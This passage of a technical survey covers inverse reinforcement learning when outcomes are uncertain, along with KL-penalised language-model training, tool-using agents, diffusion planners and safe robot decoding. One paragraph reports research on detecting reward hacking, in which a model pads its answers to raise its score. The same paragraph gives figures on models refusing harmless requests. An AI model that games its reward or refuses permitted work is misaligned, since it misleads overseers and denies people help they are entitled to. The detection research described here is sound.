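On the small map, this removes the requirement that town and queue be equal. If rewards depend only on states, a perfect fit now requires w1 + (w2 − w3)/2 = 4.60, the same condition as in causal-entropy IRL, so fear of the queue is again a possible explanation. However, the method still needs a model of the dynamics, and its error bounds grow in proportion to the model's error.

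The team tested the method on simulated bodies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to the interaction steps. The table gives the best scores with ten expert trajectories. DAC (Discriminator Actor-Critic) is an adversarial method that reuses old samples.

| Noisy task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | DAC | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 1,786 | 1,267 | 2,092 | 1,000 | 2,408 |
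| Half-Cheetah | 1,567 | 369 | 464 | 10 | 889 |
| Walker | 3,109 | 1,263 | 1,171 | 101 | 2,509 |

GAIL and AIRL had ten times as much training as the other two methods, which makes the new method's lead over them more impressive. With 1,000 expert trajectories, the lead shrank, and DAC scored slightly higher on Walker (3,531 to 3,498). Without noise, the new method scored only 6,510 on Half-Cheetah, against 10,102 for DAC and 13,499 for the expert, perhaps because its model failed to capture the more complicated motion. On two Atari games with built-in randomness, it outscored a version of AIRL for images, 323 to 148 on Space Invaders and 14,400 to 1,200 on BattleZone.

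Zhan and colleagues argue that earlier methods do poorly under noise because they derive from the deterministic maximum-entropy model. This explanation fits guided cost learning better than GAIL, which also did poorly in the noisy tests but is derived from causal entropy. Their method differs from AIRL in its shaping term, its reuse of old data and its training on trajectories generated by its model. In their ablation study, the shaping and the model-based training both helped, and the model-based training was crucial for learning from fewer samples. The scores measure how well the policies perform in the same noisy environment, so they do not show whether the learned rewards would still work after the dynamics change.

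## Which rewards can be recovered when outcomes are uncertain

A model that treats chance correctly can still infer the wrong reward. Under causal entropy, a fear of the queue and a liking for s1 explained the cautious driver's record equally well. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out how much of this ambiguity remains when the observer knows the policy and the transition probabilities exactly.

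They consider an agent that acts indefinitely, with a discount factor γ below 1, and maximises its reward plus λ times its causal entropy. The reward may depend on both the state and the action. Rearranging the soft recursion gives

r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')],

where v can be any function of the state. Cao and colleagues prove that if π gives every action a positive probability, each choice of v yields exactly one reward that has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value. No other reward produces π. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent facts. That leaves one free number per state.

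The effect can be calculated by hand for a machine with two states, A and B. Waiting leaves the machine in its current state, and pressing a switch moves it to the other state half the time. In each state, the operator is equally likely to wait or press. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, both rewards in the table produce this behaviour.

| Soft values | Wait in A | Press in A | Wait in B | Press in B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
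| 0 in both states | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1 in A, 0 in B | −0.59 | −0.14 | −0.69 | −1.14 |

With the rewards in the second row, pressing the switch in A gives 0.45 more immediate reward but lowers the expected future value by 0.45, because it risks losing A's better prospects. In B, pressing gives 0.45 less immediate reward but raises the expected future value by the same amount. If the operator stopped caring about the future, the first reward would still predict pressing half the time in both states, while the second would predict pressing 61 per cent of the time in A and 39 per cent in B.

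Setting v to zero gives the reward λ ln π(a|s), which is again the advantage function. An agent with this reward only repeats its old policy. Cao and colleagues interpret the 2008 formula as implicitly assuming such a reward, and therefore a demonstrator who ignores the future. With such a reward, every next state has the same value, so the transitions are not tilted and Equation 4 describes a real policy even when outcomes are random.

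### Watching the same agent under different odds

People's decision rules change when government policy changes, so predicting from old behaviour is risky. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Rawat and Rust report that Gillingham and colleagues' model of Danish car owners predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher fuel tax would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The car tax had varied little in the past, so the prediction has to rely heavily on the model's assumptions about preferences.

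More varied data can replace some of those assumptions. Cao and colleagues suppose that an observer sees two policies for the same reward, under different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each policy gives a version of the equation above with its own unknown values. Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward and leaves linear equations for the values. If the two environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour.

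*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the condition in terms of shaping. The reward remains ambiguous if a shaping term from the first environment and another from the second can turn it into the same new reward. Observing the operator while their discount factor is zero removes the ambiguity. The log-odds of pressing the switch in A rise from 0 to 0.45, so A's value under the old discount factor must have been 1 higher than B's.

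A change in the bridge's reliability does the same for the cautious driver. If the bridge is open with probability p, the log-odds of taking the detour are

w1 + (1 − p)(w2 − w3).

| Weights at s1, s2 and s3 | Detours, bridge open half the time | Detours, bridge open 90% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0, 1, −8.19 (fears the queue) | 99% | 71% |
| 4.60, 1, 1 (likes s1) | 99% | 99% |

If the driver knows about the improvement and detours fall to 71 per cent, the log-odds of a detour fall from 4.60 to 0.92. Dividing that drop by 0.4, the change in p, gives a gap of 9.19 between the town and the queue, which accounts for the log-odds without any contribution from s1.

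This calculation is precise only if the odds change enough. With 200 trips under each set of odds, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 1.8. If the bridge's reliability had risen only from 50 to 52 per cent, the standard error would be about 48. More generally, Cao and colleagues note that the linear equations must be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies do not become large errors in the values.

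A test of the theory used a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions, and the fitting program received the exact policies and transition probabilities. Given only the policy for γ = 0.95, the program reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly from each of six random starting points but did not recover the true reward. Adding the optimal policy for γ = 0.25 let it recover the reward consistently, up to a constant and some numerical error, and the remaining errors were about ten times smaller than before. The test confirms the algebra but doesn't show how well the method works when policies are estimated from a limited number of demonstrations.

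### Random outcomes require more actions

A deadline can provide the same kind of evidence as a second environment. Someone with one move left cares only about that move's immediate reward and the known final reward, while someone with several moves left looks further ahead. Cao and colleagues show that observing how behaviour changes as the deadline approaches can identify a reward that stays the same over time. They extend a result of Kim and colleagues (2021) from deterministic to stochastic dynamics.

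If outcomes are certain, the reward can be recovered when the agent can reach every state and can return to its starting point by two loops whose lengths have no common factor. In one example, A leads to B or C, C leads to B, and B leads back to A. The loops from A have lengths 2 and 3, and a horizon of seven steps is enough to recover the reward.

For random outcomes, their result also requires that, in every state, the number of actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities equal the number of possible next states. The small map does not meet this condition at s0, where the driver has two actions but three possible next states. Raising the value of the town and lowering that of the queue by the same amount therefore does not change the driver's choices. A second bridge, open 90 per cent of the time and leading to the same two places, would give the driver a third independent action,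 and the same change in values would then affect the driver's choices.

The same condition matters for rewards that depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues' recovery theorem for adversarial IRL requires states to be sufficiently connected, but Cao and colleagues object that it does not state precisely what role the actions play. For example, if there is only one action, random transitions can connect all the states, yet the agent's behaviour reveals nothing about its preferences. Cao and colleagues prove that connectedness is necessary and sufficient for recovery when the dynamics are deterministic or there are enough independent actions.

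### Mistaken odds and mistaken beliefs

The theorem about v also implies that a good fit is no evidence that the observer has the right dynamics. Every policy with positive action probabilities has a matching reward under any transition probabilities. If the observer assumes probabilities P̂ instead of the true P and uses the same v, the inferred reward is wrong by

γ(E_P[v(s')] − E_P̂[v(s')]).

The error is small if an action's possible outcomes have similar values and large if they don't. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state partly checks the model's assumptions, because with enough actions, most policies don't match any reward of this kind. A poor fit then shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one.

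Such errors are called misspecification, and Skalse and Abate study them in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). An observer can be wrong about how the demonstrator chooses as well as how the world responds, and the demonstrator can also be wrong about the world.

Rawat and Rust assume that the people whose preferences researchers infer act on their beliefs about consequences. The relevant transition probabilities are therefore the ones the driver believes. Suppose the bridge is open 90 per cent of the time, but the driver thinks it is open only half the time and gives the queue a reward of −8.19. An observer who uses the correct odds will infer a reward of about −45. If the driver then hears the true odds on the radio, the observer will still predict the detour on 99 per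 cent of trips, but the driver will take it on only 71 per cent.

From the choices alone, the observer cannot separate the belief from the preference. With a reward of 0 at s1 and 1 at s2, they determine only the product

(believed probability that the bridge is closed) × (1 − w3) = 4.60.

A mild dislike of the queue and great pessimism about the bridge explain the driver's choices as well as a strong dislike and optimism do. Recording how often the bridge is open doesn't help, because the driver may not know this frequency. Choices at another crossing can help if it leads to the same queue and the driver's belief about that crossing is known. Those choices reveal w3, and dividing the product by w3 then gives the driver's belief about the first bridge.

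When the driver does know the odds, the driver's choices are also evidence about the dynamics, which is a reason to estimate rewards and dynamics together. The cautious driver crossed the bridge only twice, so an estimate of its reliability from the crossings alone has a standard error of about 35 percentage points. If the observer knows that the queue's reward is −8.19, using the full record of 198 detours and two shortcuts reduces the standard error to about 8 points, but this smaller figure is valid only if the driver is not misinformed about the odds.

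### Attitudes to risk

People do buy lottery tickets, so one might defend the 2008 formula as a model of people who enjoy risk. But the formula doesn't let the data determine how much they enjoy it. If λ measures how noisy a person's choices are, the risk-seeking backup values a gamble at

λ ln E[exp(V(s')/λ)].

λ therefore sets both how consistent the person's choices are and how appealing gambling is. The hand calculations below show this for a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 1.

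| Probability of choosing a sure 1 over a sure 0 | Value of the gamble under the 2008 formula |
|---:|---:|
| 60% | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.63 |
| 95% | 0.78 |
| 99% | 0.85 |

The formula therefore has no way to represent a person who chooses consistently and also dislikes risk, although such people are hardly unusual.

Risk-sensitive IRL estimates the attitude to risk from behaviour. A simple version gives it a separate parameter κ and values a gamble at

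(1/κ) ln E[exp(κV(s'))].

With λ = 1, setting κ to 1 gives the 2008 backup. As κ approaches 0, the expression approaches the ordinary average used in causal entropy. Negative values of κ describe people who avoid risk.

The extra parameter creates another ambiguity. With rewards of 0 at s1 and 1 in town, a risk-neutral driver who assigns the queue a reward of −8.19 takes the detour on 99 per cent of trips, and so does a risk-averse driver (κ = −0.45) who assigns it only −5. Different odds again distinguish between them. If both know that the bridge is now open 90 per cent of the time, the risk-neutral driver takes the detour on 71 per cent of trips and the risk-averse driver on 87 per cent. Equation 4 fits neither driver, because it limits the detour's probability to two thirds under the original odds and 53 per cent under the new ones.

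A single κ cannot represent someone who buys both lottery tickets and insurance, because it describes a person as either always seeking risk or always avoiding it.

### How many demonstrations are enough

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study what an observer can learn from a finite number of demonstrations when the dynamics are known. They compare two ways of fitting the causal-entropy model, maximum likelihood and min-max fitting. Min-max fitting selects the reward under which the demonstrations come closest to the best attainable total of reward and entropy. For linear rewards, min-max fitting is the feature-matching method of 2010.

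For any single trajectory, the two methods are related by

min-max loss + luck = β · (−log probability of the actions),

where β is the weight on entropy and luck measures, as before, how much better the outcomes were than their averages. Luck averages to zero over unlimited data and is always zero under deterministic dynamics, so the two methods agree in both cases. On a finite record of random outcomes they can select different rewards, as they did when the cautious driver found the bridge open on both shortcuts.

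For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the error of min-max fitting with n demonstrations. Their main measure of error is the excess KL divergence, which is how much further the learned model is from the expert's trajectories than the best model of its kind. Their bound on this excess holds with high probability, given enough data, and shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas earlier bounds on the excess risk shrank only as 1/√n. The squared error in the reward weights also falls as 1/n.

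More demonstrations don't remove the ambiguities described above. The theorem measures errors in the weights only to the extent that they affect behaviour. On the original small map, more trips give a more precise value for w1 + (w2 − w3)/2 but never determine the individual weights. If no reward of the assumed form explains the expert's behaviour, the gap between the expert and the best available model also remains.

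When the dynamics are deterministic and the expert fits the model, the constant in front of 1/n is proportional to d, the number of weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Random outcomes add a term to the constant for the variation that chance causes in the feature counts.

In the cautious driver example, if the queue's reward is the only unknown and the driver takes the shortcut on 1 per cent of trips, min-max fitting needs about twice as many trips as maximum likelihood for the same precision in large samples. If the bridge is closed only 10 per cent of the time and the driver still takes the shortcut on 1 per cent of trips, min-max fitting needs about ten times as many. This is because min-max fitting matches the number of visits to the queue, which are rare and depend partly on chance, while maximum likelihood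 uses only the driver's choices.

Maximum likelihood is therefore more efficient in such cases, but it can be harder to compute because the likelihood problem, unlike the min-max problem, is generally not convex when outcomes are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with an example that has two states, x and y. The agent starts in x, where action a always leads to y and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. The agent then acts once more and receives a reward of θx for choosing a in x, θy for choosing a in y, and zero for choosing b. In the only recorded trajectory, the agent chose b, landed in y and chose a.

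Choosing a in y suggests that θy is high, but passing up the certain route to y suggests that θy is not much higher than θx. The observed actions have a probability of 27 per cent with (θx, θy) = (2, 4) and 23 per cent with (−4, 2), but only 19 per cent halfway between, at (−1, 3). A program that improves the fit step by step is therefore not generally guaranteed to find the best reward. The problem doesn't arise on the small map, where the driver makes only one choice and the likelihood has no local maxima below the highest one.

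Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm for entropy-regularised IRL can be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable when outcomes are random, even for simple problems with finitely many states. Their results are entirely theoretical, so the practical importance of the difference between the two methods is also untested.

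## Learned priors in language models and robot planners

An engineer can build the prior for a road network from a map. Nobody can write down the probabilities of English sentences or a robot's motions this way, but a generative model can learn them from recorded examples. The trained model then serves as q in the formula p(τ) = q(τ)·exp(R(τ))/Z.

### Language models trained with a KL penalty

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on existing text and then often adjust it with a reward. The reward may come from a model of human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check of, for example, whether a maths answer is correct.

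Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the reward alone is a poor target. The policy with the highest expected reward always writes the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. Developers therefore add a penalty for departing from the original model, which they call the reference model, π_ref. For a prompt x and an answer y, the aim is to

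maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by β gives the problem of an agent that pays to depart from a prior, with r/β as the reward and π_ref as the prior. The solution is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

*EXACT* (2026) derives the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), on learning to reason from demonstrations, derives it from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum as Bayes' theorem, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

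Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer, with reward 0, with probability 0.8, and the correct answer, with reward 1, with probability 0.2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.8 for the wrong answer and 0.2e ≈ 0.544 for the correct one, so the correct answer's probability rises to 0.40. With β = 0.5 it rises to 0.65, and with β = 0.1 to 0.9998. In practice, training only approximates this optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that many common algorithms optimise substitutes for the objective.

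For plain text, the formula involves no error about chance, because appending a chosen token to the text so far has only one possible result. A language model picks its tokens at random, but this randomness belongs to the policy. A policy can therefore produce any distribution over complete answers, just as it can produce any distribution over routes on a deterministic road map. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that, without discounting, a KL penalty at every step is equivalent to one penalty on the whole trajectory. Korbak and colleagues caution that a particular neural network may be unable to represent the exact optimum, but this comes from the network's limited flexibility, not from random outcomes.

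### Tool results and user replies

Many language models now act as agents that search the web, run programs or question a user. The model chooses each query, but the trajectory also includes the replies, which the model does not choose.

Suppose an agent can answer from memory, with a reward of 0, or consult a search engine. Half of all searches return a helpful page, which leads to a reward of 2, and half return a misleading one, which leads to a reward of −4. The reference model searches half the time, and β = 1. A search has an expected reward of −1, so the best real policy searches with probability e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹), or 27 per cent. Reweighting whole trajectories instead gives searching a probability of 79 per cent, and over 99 per cent of those searches return the helpful page. The agent would need control over the search engine to behave this way. (These figures and the later ones for this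 agent are hand calculations.)

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derive the correct optimum for such agents:

Q(s,a) = E[V(s')] and V(s) = β ln Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β),

with Q equal to the reward at the last step. This is the causal-entropy recursion with a reference policy added, and they trace it to Ziebart's thesis. For a complete trajectory, it implies that

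reward = β Σ ln [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + V(s_0) + luck,

where luck again measures how far the outcomes exceeded their averages.

The last term is a problem for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the log of the optimal policy contains ln Z(x), which nobody can compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Two answers to the same prompt share this term, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards, which DPO uses to predict which answer people prefer. V(s_0) cancels in the same way when two trajectories are compared, but luck doesn't, because it may differ between them.

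Xiong and colleagues' version for several rounds of tool use does not account for randomness in the tools' outputs. They emphasise that their loss is valid only if the earlier text determines each output, which is usually true for an agent that runs code to solve maths problems. If a person or another language model supplies the replies, the loss is biased and cannot lead to the optimal policy.

The search example shows how large the bias can be. Under the usual model of preferences, an answer wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its lead in reward. A search that returns a helpful page beats an answer from memory 88 per cent of the time, and one that returns a misleading page wins 2 per cent of the time, for an average of 45 per cent. The decision to search is the same in both cases, so minimising the loss fits this average and produces an agent that searches 45 per cent of the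 time instead of 27. A single comparison records that the search with the misleading page lost, but not by how much.

The loss can also make the agent search too rarely. If one search in four is worth 10 and the rest are worth −1, the best policy searches 85 per cent of the time, but the loss again produces an agent that searches only 45 per cent.

Xiong and colleagues suggest correcting the bias by training a second network to estimate V and subtracting the estimated luck from each comparison, but they leave this to future work. Their experiments used maths problems, where luck should be close to zero. Training raised the accuracy of Gemma-1.1-it-7B, a small Google model, from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on the GSM8K problem set and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on the harder MATH set. These gains do not show how well the method would work with unreliable tools.

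Later papers take one of two approaches. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the trajectory formula by assuming that software environments are deterministic. It points out that because the reference model learned in the same environment, it gives zero probability to trajectories the environment rules out, so the reweighted model does too. The assumption is reasonable for a program that always prints the same output, but it fails for a test that depends on the time of day or a network connection.

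Two papers from October 2026 average over outcomes instead. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* uses the policy that collected the data as the reference and takes the expected value of the next state after each chosen action. *SkillShift-Bench*, on web agents whose environments change, uses the same kind of recursion. Both therefore define the right target for an agent with unreliable tools, but training still has to estimate the averages from a limited number of replies.

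### Inferring rewards from a trained language model

Researchers have also applied IRL to language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) highlight the need to build neural reward models from human data in their survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. Researchers can also use IRL to infer what reward training instilled in a finished model. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) did this with a maximum-margin method, treating the outputs of RLHF-trained models as expert demonstrations.

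Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use the reweighted prior. If π_ref is the model before RLHF and π_E the model afterwards, rearranging the formula gives

r(x,y) = β ln [π_E(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

In the two-answer example with β = 1, training doubles the correct answer's probability and multiplies the wrong answer's by 0.74. The logs of these two factors differ by 1, which is the difference in reward.

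The method needs only samples from the two models, not their probabilities. For each prompt, it mixes one answer from the trained model with four from the original and trains a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer. The network's scores then approximate the log ratio. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so the method can compare answers to the same prompt but not answers to different prompts. It also recovers r/β instead of r, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

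Beigi and colleagues tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They claim in the introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every case, but 0.89 is the highest value in their results table. The two rewards agreed on 84 to 88 per cent of pairwise comparisons. The team then trained the original model on the recovered rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the resulting models' answers over those of the RLHF-trained models 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no overall preference. In a separate comparison, DPO copied the trained model slightly better, with a win rate of 49.6 per cent against 48.1, but it doesn't produce a separate reward network that researchers can inspect.

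The inspection is meant to find reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving its answers, for example by padding them. The team split the recovered reward into contributions from many learned features and flagged those that were unusually high on known examples of hacking. A score built from the flagged features separated hacked from normal answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple rules, such as checking length, scored 0.58 to 0.79. In one test, penalising the flagged features cut the model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it may miss kinds that nobody has yet noticed.

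These tests used ordinary text answers, for which the formula is exact. For the search agent, the method would give wrong scores even with unlimited data. Both models use the same search engine, so the probabilities of its results cancel from the log ratio, which then depends only on the decision to search. If RLHF produced the best real policy, the method would score a search 1 below answering from memory whether the page was helpful or misleading, while the true differences are +2 and −4 respectively. For the same reason, the cautious driver's queue looked as attractive as the town.

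### Diffusion planners

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove random noise that has been added to recorded examples. To generate a new example, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps. In 2022, Janner and colleagues used this method for planning in a system called Diffuser, which generates a whole sequence of future states and actions, executes the first action, and then plans again.

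Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, explain Diffuser in terms of Levine's conditioning on success. The diffusion model supplies the prior over trajectories, q(τ), and a second network predicts the reward, R(τ). The gradient of ln[q(τ)·exp(R(τ))] is the gradient of ln q(τ) plus the gradient of R(τ), and the diffusion model already estimates the first term. The planner therefore adds the gradient of the predicted reward at every denoising step, scaled by a weight that users can adjust. The result approximates a sample from the reweighted prior.

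Reweighting is riskier with a learned prior than with known dynamics. Equation 4 gives impossible trajectories no weight, but a learned prior only approximates feasibility, so it may give a little probability to motions that the robot cannot perform. Suppose a robot's current speed determines its next position, but the prior predicts a Gaussian centred on that position with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If every centimetre forward adds 2 units of reward, the reweighted Gaussian is centred 2 cm ahead of the only position the robot can reach. Doubling the reward per centimetre doubles this error. Replanning after every action limits the harm, because the robot takes only one action from each plan.

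Random outcomes also cause the same error as in the small map. A diffusion model could perfectly learn the trips of a driver who tosses a coin at s0. Reweighting those trips with a reward of −100 in the queue would still reproduce Equation 4, and the bridge would be open in almost every plan that uses the shortcut. Replanning would not help once the driver is in the queue.

Nuti and colleagues also reversed the process to extract a reward from two diffusion models: a base model that imitates undirected or poor behaviour, and an expert model that imitates good behaviour. Their method trains a reward network whose gradient matches the difference between the two models' outputs, without a simulator or repeated planning. They prove that if both models are free of error, the reward is unique up to an added constant. Real models contain errors, and the difference between their outputs may not be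 the gradient of any function, so the method looks for the reward whose gradient is closest to that difference.

The main test used simulated mazes in which a ball rolls towards a goal. For each of four mazes, the team trained a base model on trips between random places and eight expert models, each with its own fixed goal. The learned reward peaked at the true goal in 78 per cent of cases. In a second test, they used the learned reward to steer a poor model of three simulated walking or running bodies. The average score rose from 27.8 to 32.4, mostly because one body, Walker2D, improved from 28.2 to 38.4. Steering with a network trained only to distinguish the two kinds of trajectory barely helped, with an average score of 27.8.

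The extracted reward also raised the average score of a better model, not seen during training, from 71.4 to 78.8. This is some evidence that the reward captures more than the flaws of one base model. None of these tests isolates random outcomes, and the method shares a weakness with that of Beigi and colleagues. If the base and the expert face the same odds, the odds cancel, and lucky and unlucky results of the same action look equally good.

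### Feasible-future decoding

Steering a plan towards reward cannot guarantee that it is possible or safe. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) restrict the prior explicitly in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*. They work with vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands, and they leave the trained network unchanged. They address the case where a robot makes a harmless move into a position from which it is unlikely to finish its task safely.

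Let H be the history so far and p0(τ|H) the distribution of futures if the unchanged policy stays in control. Their target distribution is

q*(τ|H) = p0(τ|H) · 1{τ ∈ G} · exp(βR(τ) − λC(τ)) / Z(H),

where R is reward, C is safety cost, and β and λ are their weights. The set G contains the trajectories that complete the task within a safety limit, and the indicator 1{τ ∈ G} removes all others. Nguyen and colleagues call the trajectories in G feasible, which is a stricter use of the word than in the rest of this subject, where a trajectory need only be possible under the dynamics. They specify G in advance, whereas constraint inference would learn it from demonstrations.

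A robot has to choose its next action, not a whole future. Adding up the target over all futures that begin with action a gives

q*(a|H) ∝ π(a|H) · exp(βR_now − λC_now) · Z_feas(H,a),

where R_now and C_now are the parts of reward and cost that the action itself determines. The last factor, the feasible-future mass, is the average of 1{τ ∈ G}·exp(βR_later − λC_later) over what may follow. If β and λ are zero, it is simply the probability that the unchanged policy will finish the task safely after a.

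In one of their examples, a policy chooses among four actions with probabilities of 16/27, 8/27, 2/27 and 1/27. The first is immediately unsafe. The second is safe at first but leaves no safe way to finish. The third leads to a safe finish a quarter of the time, and the fourth always does. Multiplying each probability by the action's feasible-future mass eliminates the first two actions and ranks the fourth above the third, although the policy gave the fourth the lowest probability.

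The target still reweights the environment along with the policy, and Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a reference distribution, not a solution to the full control problem. On the small map, let G contain the trips that reach town, set β and λ to zero, and let the unchanged policy choose each road with probability 1/2. The feasible-future mass is 1 for the detour and 1/2 for the shortcut, so the target gives the two roads the same probabilities as Equation 4 does. The team's ideal rule picks the highest-scoring action rather than sampling, so it chooses the detour. But if the unchanged policy preferred the shortcut three to one, the shortcut would score 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 against 0.25 for the detour, and the rule would choose the shortcut. As in Equation 4, even excluding bad outcomes penalizes risky actions only mildly, because an action that ends in disaster one time in ten loses only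 a tenth of its weight.

Computing the feasible-future mass would require simulating many futures before every move. VICS-G, the method the team tested, uses a substitute that takes less computation. It intervenes only after a warning sign, such as the policy repeating a move that has just failed. It then ranks up to 13 candidate actions by the policy's preference, a local safety estimate and a score based on recent events. The last score is not a calibrated estimate of the feasible-future mass.

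The team tested the robot in simulated homes, where it had to pick up an object, find one, or do both (Fetch). For each task, they used one policy trained mainly for success and another trained for safety as well.

| Task and policy | Success, unchanged | Success, VICS-G | Safety cost, unchanged | Safety cost, VICS-G |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pick up, standard | 89.4% | 89.4% | 1.66 | 1.63 |
| Pick up, safety-trained | 92.5% | 93.1% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
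| Find, standard | 78.0% | 75.5% | 7.97 | 3.39 |
| Find, safety-trained | 85.0% | 85.0% | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| Fetch, standard | 48.8% | 51.2% | 15.05 | 10.78 |
| Fetch, safety-trained | 57.0% | 55.8% | 3.47 | 3.01 |

Safety cost fell by 1.9 to 57.5 per cent across all six settings, with little change in success rate. A rival method that considers only the safety of the next move had even lower safety costs, but its success rate was 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points below the unchanged policy's. Its episodes also ended sooner, which gave the robot fewer chances to hit anything.

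The contribution of the score for future prospects is less clear. Adding it to VICS-G lowered the average cost in four of the six settings, but with the standard policy on the finding task, it raised the cost and reduced success by three points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reacting to failed moves.

A variant called VICS-R comes closer to the theory. At most once per episode, it simulates four futures for each of up to three actions and picks the action most likely to lead to completion without any safety cost. However, the simulated futures followed VICS-G instead of the unchanged policy that defines the target. On the fetching task with the safety-trained policy, 52 of 172 episodes (30.2 per cent) succeeded without any safety cost, compared with 48 (27.9 per cent) for VICS-G. This difference could easily be chance. Overall success stayed at 58.7 per cent.
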